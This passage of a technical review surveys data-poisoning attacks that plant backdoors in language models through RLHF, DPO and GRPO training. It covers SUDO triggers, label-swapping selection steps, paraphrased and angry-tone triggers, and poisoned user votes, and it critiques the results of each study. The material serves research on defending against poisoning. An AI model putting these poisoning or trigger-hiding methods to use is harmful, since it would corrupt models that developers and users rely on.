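At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker has altered just 212 pairs, and a developer who checks only clean accuracy won't notice the attack. The reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs is 42.5%, not far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the trigger mostly makes its verdicts close to random. A 7B reward model that reversed every one of its normal verdicts would score about 27% on triggered pairs. The poisoned model gets close to that only at a rate of 4% or 5%, which requires around ten times as many altered pairs.

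Rando and Tramèr also compared the score gap between the two answers with and without the trigger. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs with the largest gaps without the trigger came to have the largest gaps in the wrong direction with it. The reward model had apparently learned to reverse its existing scoring of harmful and harmless answers when the trigger was present. That would explain why it needed so few poisoned examples, since the correctly labeled pairs had already trained it to distinguish the two.

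The attacker's choice of pairs made little difference. Poisoning the most harmful conversations, as ranked by a clean reward model, worked slightly worse than random choice at a 0.5% poisoning rate (49.1% accuracy on triggered pairs) and better at 3% (29.0%). Poisoning only conversations about murder gave 54.4% and 30.2% at the same two rates. The choice of trigger mattered even less. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a jumble of symbols, produced much the same curve.

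### The policy holds out longer

Rando and Tramèr tested the finished chat models by generating answers to 224 prompts from the test set, with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data then scored the answers for harmfulness. They removed the trigger before scoring so that any difference in scores came from the answers alone.

After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for the 7B and 13B models. Five percent is about 2,130 preference pairs, ten times the number that had disrupted the reward model. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning that many is probably impractical for a real attacker. Two average InstructGPT contractors would have supplied that share.

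The reward model's accuracy cannot explain why a 5% poisoning rate worked and 4% did not, since accuracy on triggered pairs was 30.4% at the 4% rate and 28.2% at the 5% rate, a small difference. Both sizes of policy trained against 7B reward models. The obstacle is in the second stage, where the labeler controls neither the answers nor the scores and has to wait for the policy to write something harmful after the trigger.

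There are few opportunities for that. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a pass through the data contains about 425 triggered prompts. If the policy complies with one in ten of them, training rewards about 43 harmful answers, while more than 42,000 clean prompts push the same network toward harmless ones. Refusing, once learned on clean prompts, probably carries over to triggered prompts. Raising the poisoning rate helps the attacker because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong predictions and gives the policy more prompts where harmful answers are rewarded.

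They also suggest that training on human feedback resists poisoning because honest labelers often disagree, so the training already has to tolerate noise. This can't be the main reason, because tolerance of bad labels should protect the reward model first, and the reward model was the part that failed at 0.5%. The gap also doesn't protect DPO, which skips the reward model.

The average score on clean prompts stayed level as poisoning increased, which Rando and Tramèr take as a sign that the attack would be hard to notice. But in their printed samples at 10% poisoning, both models often answered untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis. Such answers are harmless, but any user would report them as a fault. The training recipe was partly responsible, since the unpoisoned 7B model kept answering "Sorry, what?". Many of the triggered answers at 10% were also only a few words of agreement, so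 a low score often reflects the model's willingness to comply rather than usable help.

A contest the following year used the same attack at a much higher rate. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe five 7B models, each with a different trigger, that they poisoned at 25% to ensure strong backdoors. The models' answers scored between 1.88 and 3.33 on average without a trigger, and between −5.11 and −12.09 with the right one. Random strings also lowered the scores, but far less, with the largest drop from 2.78 to −0.50 in the first model.

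### What lowered the threshold

Rando and Tramèr looked for conditions under which a 3% poisoning rate would be enough to backdoor the policy. The 3% attack succeeded when they trained with two passes of PPO instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with a single pass. They conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the policy sees, because two passes at 3% include more of those prompts (about 2,550) than one pass at 5%. However, the two runs also differed in other ways. The reward model in the 3% run was less thoroughly poisoned (38.2% accuracy, against 28.2% in the 5% run), and the second pass repeated prompts from the first.

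Rando and Tramèr also report that a 3% poisoning rate produced a backdoor when all the poisoned pairs concerned murder. The backdoor was effective on that topic and had limited effect on others. Selecting the most harmful conversations to poison made little difference to the reward model, and they report no success at 3% with that method.

They also wondered whether training for harmlessness alone was distorting the results, since a model can satisfy that goal by refusing every request. They added Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to both the reward model's data and PPO, but the backdoor generalized no better.

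### Does reinforcement learning make the backdoor universal?

When the attack worked, the trigger elicited harmful answers even on prompts and topics absent from the training data. Rando and Tramèr attribute this generalization to PPO. To test this, they trained 7B models on the same poisoned data with SFT alone, at the 5% and 10% poisoning rates where PPO had succeeded, and found that the backdoor did not generalize to unseen prompts. In their web summary, they write more bluntly than in the paper that "RLHF can enable universal backdoors, but SFT cannot."

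Later experiments contradict the second half of that sentence. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 refusal examples in an SFT dataset. Before any preference training, the model complied with more than 90% of held-out harmful questions when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also tested on harmful prompts absent from fine-tuning. The share of triggered prompts that the model answered with "Sure" rose rapidly toward 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned samples, although "Sure" shows agreement and not necessarily harmful content. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also planted jailbreak backdoors through SFT.

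The training data may account for the different outcomes. All three of the later experiments paired harmful questions with compliant answers when the trigger was present and with plain refusals when it was absent, which made the trigger's meaning easy to learn. The two answers in Anthropic's comparisons often differ much less. Sanderson and colleagues print one pair from that dataset in which a user asks how to ambush a politician. In one answer, the model claims to have no idea, and in the other it exclaims that this is a very serious question. If those labels are swapped, a model that imitates the preferred answer learns almost nothing about complying. A reward model can learn more from such weak evidence because it is trained on the difference between the two answers.

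The murder experiment raises a further doubt about PPO's role. Rando and Tramèr evaluated all their reward models on the same general test set, so the 30.2% accuracy means that poisoned murder conversations had reversed the reward model's rankings on other harmful topics too. The policy trained with PPO on the same poisoned data misbehaved mainly on murder. If PPO were the source of the generalization, one would expect the policy to generalize at least as widely as the reward model. It seems more likely that the reward model generalized readily, while the policy learned to misbehave on the kinds of prompts where the trigger had appeared in training. In the main experiment, those prompts were drawn at random from every topic.

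So a universal backdoor does not require reinforcement learning. The original claim still holds in a narrower form. On noisy comparison data, the backdoor generalized when the language model was trained with a reward model and PPO, but not when it was trained to imitate the preferred answers.

### The conditions behind the 5%

The attack depends on the company using the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO, an assumption Rando and Tramèr call crucial. If the company used new prompts for PPO, "SUDO" would never appear at that stage, and the policy would not learn what it does. Anthropic's published procedure reused prompts. It also let the same person write a prompt and judge the answers to it, with no check for malicious labels. Assigning those jobs to different people would make the attack harder, because the attacker could no longer be sure of judging the answers to prompts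 that contain the trigger.

The experiment may also have understated the danger because the answers in the dataset came from Anthropic's models, not from LLaMA-2. The attacker therefore could not look for prompts on which LLaMA-2 already tended to misbehave. An attacker could try this in a live training run, where labelers compare the model's own answers as it learns. Rando and Tramèr warn that the dynamics might differ in that setting.

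The starting model is a more serious complication because its SFT data contained the preferred answer from each pair, including the poisoned ones. It had therefore already been trained to give harmful answers after "SUDO" before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works from a benign starting model, but Sanderson and colleagues found in 2026 that poisoning the reward model alone failed even at 5%. The 5% threshold is therefore best read as applying to an attacker whose data enter both SFT and reward-model training.

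### BadGPT: a task with only two answers

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, April 2023) reported a backdoor planted through a reward model before Rando and Tramèr did. It describes this as the first backdoor attack on reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models. The attacker is a supplier who either controls the whole training process or gives away a reward model and training code for others to use on their own models. Either way, the attacker has far more access than a labeler.

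The policy was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. With a poisoning rate of 10% and the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger, the attack success rate was 97.23% for the reward model and 98.37% for the policy after PPO. The policy's accuracy on clean reviews was 92.64%, about one percentage point below that of a model trained without the attack.

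The gap between reward model and policy that hindered Rando and Tramèr does not appear here, most likely because of the task. The policy only has to answer "positive" or "negative", so it often gives the attacker's answer by chance. The result shows that a poisoned reward model can carry a backdoor into a policy, but it is little evidence that the same would happen in open-ended conversation.

### RankPoison: longer answers from swapped labels alone

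In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that both earlier attacks require editing prompts, while labelers can usually only rank answers, and that words like "cf" and "SUDO" would stand out in a dataset. Their method, RankPoison, changes only the labels. The goal is to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when providers charge by the token.

The attacker needs to encourage length without visibly damaging the model's safety, and chooses the pairs accordingly:

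1. Find the pairs in which the labeler preferred the shorter answer.
2. Among these, keep the ones whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that swapping their labels does little to distort its sense of harm.
3. From what remains, take the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset, and swap their labels.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to a public dataset of 330,000 safety comparisons and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained one on 73.10% of test prompts, compared with 57.09% when they instead swapped a random 5% from the pairs found in the first step. Poisoning raised the average length from 63 tokens to 86 and the share of harmful answers from 7.41% to 9.90%. With the random swaps, 13.65% of answers were harmful. Without the second step, the average length rose to 116 tokens,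 but 16.67% of answers were harmful.

This reward model had hardly changed. It scored the longer answer higher in 50.17% of test pairs, up from 41.52%. That small change was enough to affect the policy, whereas in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, even a reward model that had reversed most of its rankings could fail to change the policy. The results differ because any two sampled answers differ in length, so PPO always has something to reward, while a model in safety training writes fewer and fewer harmful answers for PPO to reward.

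Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor version, in which the trigger was a question beginning with "How" and they swapped labels only in pairs with such questions. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70.15% of "How" questions, but also on 54.37% of the rest. Average length rose from 65 to 81 tokens with the trigger and from 62 to 71 without it. The backdoor is weak because the planted behavior often appeared without the trigger. The rate of harmful answers to untriggered questions also rose, from 8.49% to 14.26%, which an owner might notice sooner than the change in length.

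An attack on tone had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues swapped 5% of labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, and the trained model then used exclamation marks in 76.31% of its responses, against 1.70% for the clean model. This behavior had no trigger. The method's main practical limitation is that the attacker must see the entire preference dataset to pick the best pairs, while a single labeler sees only their own share.

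### Best-of-Venom: favoring a chosen name

In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, April 2024), the attacker adds already labeled preference pairs to a public dataset that developers download, rather than labeling anyone's answers. The attack uses no trigger and aims to make the trained model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light.

They had Google's PaLM 2 model rewrite good answers so that each mentioned the name in the desired tone, then built three types of pairs. The first type ranks the rewritten answer above the answer that the original labeler rejected. The second ranks it above a version that mentions the name in the opposite tone. The third ranks the originally rejected answer above that opposite-tone version. The pairs with opposite-tone answers were essential for controlling sentiment. Without them, the reward model favored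 practically any answer that mentioned the name, regardless of tone.

The poisoned pairs made up 1% (3,500 pairs) of a Stanford dataset drawn from Reddit and 4.6% (2,000 pairs) of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Some of the rewritten answers also went into the SFT data. Baumgärtner and colleagues then used Best-of-N, a simpler procedure than PPO. The policy generates 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy trains to imitate the chosen answers. They ran three rounds on FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model.

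Six names, two tones and two datasets made 24 cases. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a case as a success if wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers after the third round, and 18 cases qualified. Ten of the 12 positive cases ended above 90%, which is hardly subtle, since most of the questions had nothing to do with the name. Negative mentions were harder to plant. The course of five cases shows how much the results varied:

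| Dataset and target | Poisoned answer outscores the original preferred one | Wanted mentions after SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: refugees, positive | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Anthropic: Shell, negative | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Anthropic: Pfizer, negative | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Stanford: Coca-Cola, positive | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
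| Stanford: Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues derive two thresholds from the 24 cases. The attack succeeded in every case where the model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of answers after SFT. In all but one of the successful cases, the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the original preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a name that the clean model already mentions more than 5.3% of the time.

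A rate above 5.3% was sufficient in these experiments but not necessary, since the refugees case began at 3.1% and the successful Shell case at 1.5%. A strongly poisoned reward model was not sufficient, as the Coca-Cola row shows. The thresholds come from Best-of-N on models whose SFT data contained the poison, as it did for Rando and Tramèr's starting model, so they may not carry over to PPO.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attack that poisoned only the SFT data by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policies' answers. The reward model rarely picked an answer with the planted mention unless most of the answers contained it. The researchers therefore recommend that developers take SFT data and reward-model data from different sources.

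## Poisoned preference pairs in direct preference optimization, and triggers beyond a fixed word

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor did not transfer easily from the reward model to the policy, because PPO can reward a harmful answer only after the policy has generated one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes that obstacle by training the model directly on the preference pairs.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The model samples no answers during training and receives no reward. DPO is still the natural comparison to PPO with a reward model, because both pursue the same objective and use the same kind of data. An attacker can therefore submit identical poisoned pairs to either procedure.

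### The gradient acts on the attacker's text

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximizes, which is reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the reward model's loss. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving a loss that depends only on the policy being trained:

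$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_c) - \hat r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. A training step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_r) - \hat r(x, y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

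which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely its text. If an attacker submits a marigold question whose preferred answer ends in "Fair winds", DPO raises the probability of that phrase from the first step.

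The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the chosen answer one that the model would write. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs favored a negative view of AI whenever AI was the topic. After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the rejected answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, however, the two models expressed the negative view only 30% and 7% of the time, up from 1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference failed to generalize to new prompts or the models failed to write what they had learned to prefer.

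### Random and selected poisons

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on the same dataset, using DPO to train 7B versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

In one version, they chose the poisoned pairs at random. In another, they first trained a DPO model on clean data, calculated the gap $\hat r(x, y_c) - \hat r(x, y_r)$ for every pair, and poisoned the pairs with the largest gaps. The clean model separated the answers in these pairs most sharply, so swapping their labels reverses the preferences it had learned most strongly. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of the poisoned Llama 2 models' answers, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

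| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, about 212 selected pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that an attacker can poison DPO with 0.5% of the data, while PPO requires at least 4%.

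The table supports a narrower claim. DPO also needed about 4% when the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, so most of the reduction to 0.5% comes from how the pairs were selected. The 0.5% attack also needed more than two passes over the data, since two passes barely changed the rating. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who mostly trained for a single pass, and Pathmanathan and colleagues did not rerun PPO. They note that selecting pairs by reward gap had not helped against PPO, and suspect that PPO's two-stage structure makes such attacks less effective.

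Selecting pairs is also demanding because the attacker needs the whole dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the victim model. Another model is a poor substitute, since the top-ranked pairs differ between models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle both images and text. It scores each candidate pair by estimating how much one DPO step on that pair would reduce the preference that the attacker wants to reverse.

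A direct comparison of DPO and PPO shows a much smaller gap. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used both algorithms to train Gemma-2B on the same kind of poisoned data. With "SUDO" as the trigger and 1% of the data poisoned, the DPO model gave harmful answers to 67.5% of triggered requests and the PPO model to 62.5%. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 68.0% for DPO and 70.1% for PPO. Their SFT data also contained the poison, so the model could already write the harmful answers, which probably removed much of PPO's disadvantage.

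*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proves that DPO becomes less susceptible to poisoning, relative to training with a reward model, as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. The proof applies to log-linear policies, which are much simpler than language models.

### Model size and the amount of poison

Better evidence of DPO's exposure comes from attacks that leave the SFT data clean. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. In the first attack, they poisoned 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each preferred answer so that it mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured success as the increase in mentions over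 a clean model.

The average increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Trump rose by 95.9 points. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the names about as often as clean ones did, though Llama-2-13B's rate for Starbucks changed by 16 points.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8.0 points at 0.5B, 31.0 at 7B, 78.3 at 14B and 54.0 at 32B. In Llama 2, it fell from 66.9 points at 7B to 12.0 at 13B. The increase also depended on the chosen term. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B added 47.0 points for "Trump" and 0.8 for "immigration".

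The second attack swapped labels in 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset to make models less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions, when the trigger appeared. Larger Qwen-2.5 models were consistently more vulnerable. Their average drop in score, as measured by a separate reward model, grew from 16.3 points at 0.5B parameters to 33.5 at 32B. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points across all the models, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

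Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency $f$ of the planted name. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the result was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

with $r$ as a fraction. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. The curve puts Tesla in 0.25% of answers at a poisoning rate of 1%, in 4.5% at 3%, and in 79% at 5%.

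On this curve, the attack has almost no effect below a 1% poisoning rate and most of its effect above 3%. This suggests the opposite of what Fu and colleagues conclude from the log-linear relationship, which is that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The fit is also only a rough guide, since for Trump in the same model it predicts a frequency above 100% at a 3% poisoning rate.

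Other preference-learning algorithms helped little. On Llama-2-7B, IPO, the most resistant of four alternatives, reduced average attack success from 30.0 points to 22.7. rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, reduced it only to 28.6.

### From a fixed word to a class of inputs

The wording of the trigger mattered far more in PoisonBench than in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. In Llama-3-8B, "SUDO" raised mentions of Tesla by 96.6 points and "energy saving mode" by 93.6, compared with 6.7 for "please" and 5.6 for "What do you think?". Phrases that clash with the surrounding text probably work better because they make poisoned prompts easier to distinguish from clean ones.

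Someone searching the training data for a fixed trigger can find it by counting repeated phrases, because the most effective strings are odd and recur in hundreds or thousands of prompts. Someone who has only the finished model must guess the string, although a close guess may partly trigger the backdoor. In an earlier version of PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues tried six rewordings of "What do you think?" on Llama-3-8B. They lowered its helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original phrase.

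A model can also generalize to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues attached the year 2024 or 2025 to poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for 2022 and 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. Among unseen years, the score was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026, and 32 for 2027. The effect was similar but weaker for version numbers, with scores of 50 and 54 for the two poisoned versions and 56 for the next two.

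Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once deployed. But the training data marked examples on both sides of the cutoff, and the model only had to extend the pattern, so the experiment does not test whether a model can detect on its own that training has ended. An auditor can find this rule more easily than a single trigger string, because any year after the cutoff activates the backdoor. However, blocking only the years in the poisoned data would not stop other later years from activating it.

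A trigger can also be a way of phrasing. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reword each prompt while keeping its meaning. Two other models tried to recognize the reworded prompts, and training rewarded wordings that the stronger one detected and the weaker one missed. Without the weaker detector, the rewording model inserted the same string into every prompt.

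Poisoning about 3% of a DPO dataset with these rewordings worked roughly as well as using a fixed sentence. The researchers sampled 100 rewordings for each of 512 test prompts, and on average 40% to 60% of them set off the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% of rewordings from an ordinary style paraphraser.

A search for repeated strings does not find a paraphrasable trigger, and finding one working example is not enough to remove the backdoor. In a removal test, the defender attached discovered triggers to clean prompts and retrained the model on good answers. This largely worked when the trigger was a fixed sentence, since the defender had only one trigger to find, but backdoors with reworded triggers survived much better, even when the defender had found 1,000 of the triggers. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, weakened both kinds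 of backdoor without requiring the defender to list the triggers.

The broadest triggers are whole classes of inputs, such as the topic of AI in Wu and colleagues' experiment. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses DPO with triggers based on meaning, but its attacker builds the model and controls all the training data. In GREAT, the attacker is a labeler who can alter only a small share of the pairs, and the trigger is anger in a request with violent intent. Dutta and colleagues generated about 5,000 angry sentences with GPT-4.1, grouped them by similarity, and used the most typical sentence from each group in the poisoned pairs. They held back 560 other sentences to test whether the model had learned to respond to anger in general.

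The results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO, were as follows. Each figure is the share of answers that were harmful.

| Poisoning rate | Trigger in the poisoned pairs | Normal inputs | Triggers used in training | Unseen angry sentences | Angry sentences on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | "SUDO" | 23.5% | 71.0% | 47.8% | 44.1% |
| 1% | 100 random angry sentences | 23.6% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
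| 1% | 100 typical angry sentences | 23.7% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| 10% | "SUDO" | 28.0% | 87.4% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 2,000 random angry sentences | 28.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 2,000 typical angry sentences | 28.1% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

With typical sentences, the backdoor worked about as well on unseen triggers as on those in the training data. These figures overstate what the model learned about anger, because a model whose poisoned pairs contained only "SUDO" still gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. The angry training sentences added 24 points at the 1% rate and 34 points at 10%. These models also gave harmful answers to about a quarter of normal inputs, so they were poorly aligned to begin with.

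Such a trigger is hard to find in the dataset because no string stands out. Each angry sentence appeared only two to four times, and adding it raised a standard measure of unnatural text by 2.7%, compared with 59% for "SUDO". When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-5.2 inspect the data, it detected more of the poison if they told it what kind of emotional trigger to expect.

The finished model is easier to test, because an auditor who suspects that anger is the trigger can write any angry request and compare the model's answer with its answer to a calm version. But it is hard to think of testing for anger in the first place, because an attacker could have chosen from many topics, tones and types of user. Ordinary users may also set off a broad trigger by accident, so it is less likely to stay hidden for long.

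### Votes from ordinary users

Attackers who write or relabel preference pairs need some access to the dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only chat with the model and rate its answers. This attacker can't write the model's answers, which is the same obstacle as in PPO. To get around it, they prompt the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. They upvote the false statement and downvote the true one, and the company later trains on those votes.

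The simulated attack on Zephyr-7B used 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. Most experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. One false claim was about an invented animal called a wag. After training, the model chose the false description in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%, and in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?".

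These figures overstate how often a user would see the false claim. When the questions were open-ended, the model went back to its original answers about wags and fake financial news. Even with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned items, the model switched off a security check in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, perhaps because it already knew how to write the code that way.

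Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions about wags and 5% for open-ended ones. One user is also unlikely to supply a tenth of a large company's feedback, though the attack may not need that much. In a multiple-choice test on fake financial news, the model still gave the false answer 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, up from 34% before training.

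These votes did not plant a backdoor in the strict sense. The request for a random choice appears only in the attacker's training prompts, and the researchers tested the model on ordinary questions without it. Counting the word "wag" as a trigger would make any false belief a backdoor, since a false belief shows up only when someone raises the subject. Hillel and colleagues did not test whether votes could tie the false answer to a separate trigger, so that people who asked about wags without the trigger would still get the truth.

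## Poisoned prompts when the reward is an automatic check

Much reinforcement learning now uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check instead of labelers' preferences. Guo and colleagues, who presented their paper at ACL in July 2026, planted a jailbreak backdoor in GRPO-trained models by adding 200 prompts to the training set, without changing the checker. Swapping preference labels can't poison this kind of training because it doesn't use them, so Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their experiments. They call GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction".

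Both can be right because they are talking about different data. An attacker can't swap labels where there are none, but every training item still contains a question and a reference answer, which developers often download from public datasets. Sanderson and colleagues go too far only in claiming that an attacker has no way into this stage. They argued this without testing it and assumed that one trusted operator generates all the completions. Blagoev and colleagues similarly write that poisoning a reward model is "not applicable to GRPO", but they attack GRPO through the completions instead.

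The protection also comes from the automatic check, not from GRPO. GRPO needs only a number for each completion, so a developer who gets that number from a model trained on human preferences is exposed to bad labels again. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a common view that automatic checks are less prone than learned reward models to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. It also cites experiments in which reward hacking still occurred when the KL penalty was weak. Guo and colleagues' attack can succeed without the check failing, because every completion that earns the reward contains a correct answer.

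### A refusal that forfeits the reward

Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary, checkable math problem with a harmful request. The trigger is a long instruction placed before both, which links them so that a model that refuses the request also stops before solving the problem. The checker then finds no answer and gives no reward. A model that complies can go on to solve the problem and earn the reward, even though the checker scores only the math.

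A harmless version would be a marigold question with instructions to either write "Fair winds" or leave the whole question unanswered. Suppose the model writes eight completions. Four decline, three include the phrase and solve the problem, and one includes the phrase but gets the arithmetic wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, GRPO gives the three successes an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Training makes the wrong answer with the phrase less likely, but completions with the phrase have an average advantage of +0.77, compared with −0.77 for those without it, so the phrase becomes more common.

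The attacker still needs the model to comply sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful answers rare without removing them. They tried several jailbreak methods and found that each succeeded on more requests as they sampled more answers. Reinforcement learning also samples many answers, and eight completions for each of 200 prompts over five passes through the data give the model 8,000 chances to comply.

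A completion that skipped the harmful request and solved the problem would earn the same reward, so the attack works only if the model rarely responds that way. The results suggest that it rarely did.

An attacker who supplies questions could also give them false reference answers, which would act much like swapped labels. Guo and colleagues instead took their problems and answers from the ordinary training data, so a developer who checked the answer key would find nothing wrong.

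### What 200 prompts did

Guo and colleagues trained five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems. Adding 200 poisoned prompts to each set gives poisoning rates of 2.4%, 1.5% and 2.0%, respectively. The table shows the results for math. "Harmful" is the attack success rate, and each pair of figures compares a model trained only on clean problems with one also trained on the poisoned prompts.

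| Model | Harmful, before training | Harmful, clean training | Harmful, poisoned training | Math accuracy, clean / poisoned | Safety score without trigger, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 / 63.5 | 32.5 / 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 / 65.0 | 33.5 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 / 68.1 | 37.1 / 36.8 |
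| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 / 21.2 | 28.2 / 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 / 38.1 | 22.6 / 22.1 |

Science and programming gave similar figures. Over all 15 combinations of model and task, the attack success rate averaged 69%, about 55 percentage points higher than for the original models. The abstract says the trigger degrades safety by 73% on average, which doesn't match the paper's results.

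The poison had little effect on the models' ordinary performance. Math accuracy was within 1.4 points of a cleanly trained model's, and the safety score, which covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, was within 0.6. Llama-3-8B's safety score fell from 27.6 before training to 22.1 afterwards, but clean training also lowered it, to 22.6. By the paper's definition, a model that handled every request properly would score 100. These scores are oddly low for models with safety training, so the comparisons between runs are more useful than the levels. The curves a developer would watch during training, such as average reward, also looked normal.

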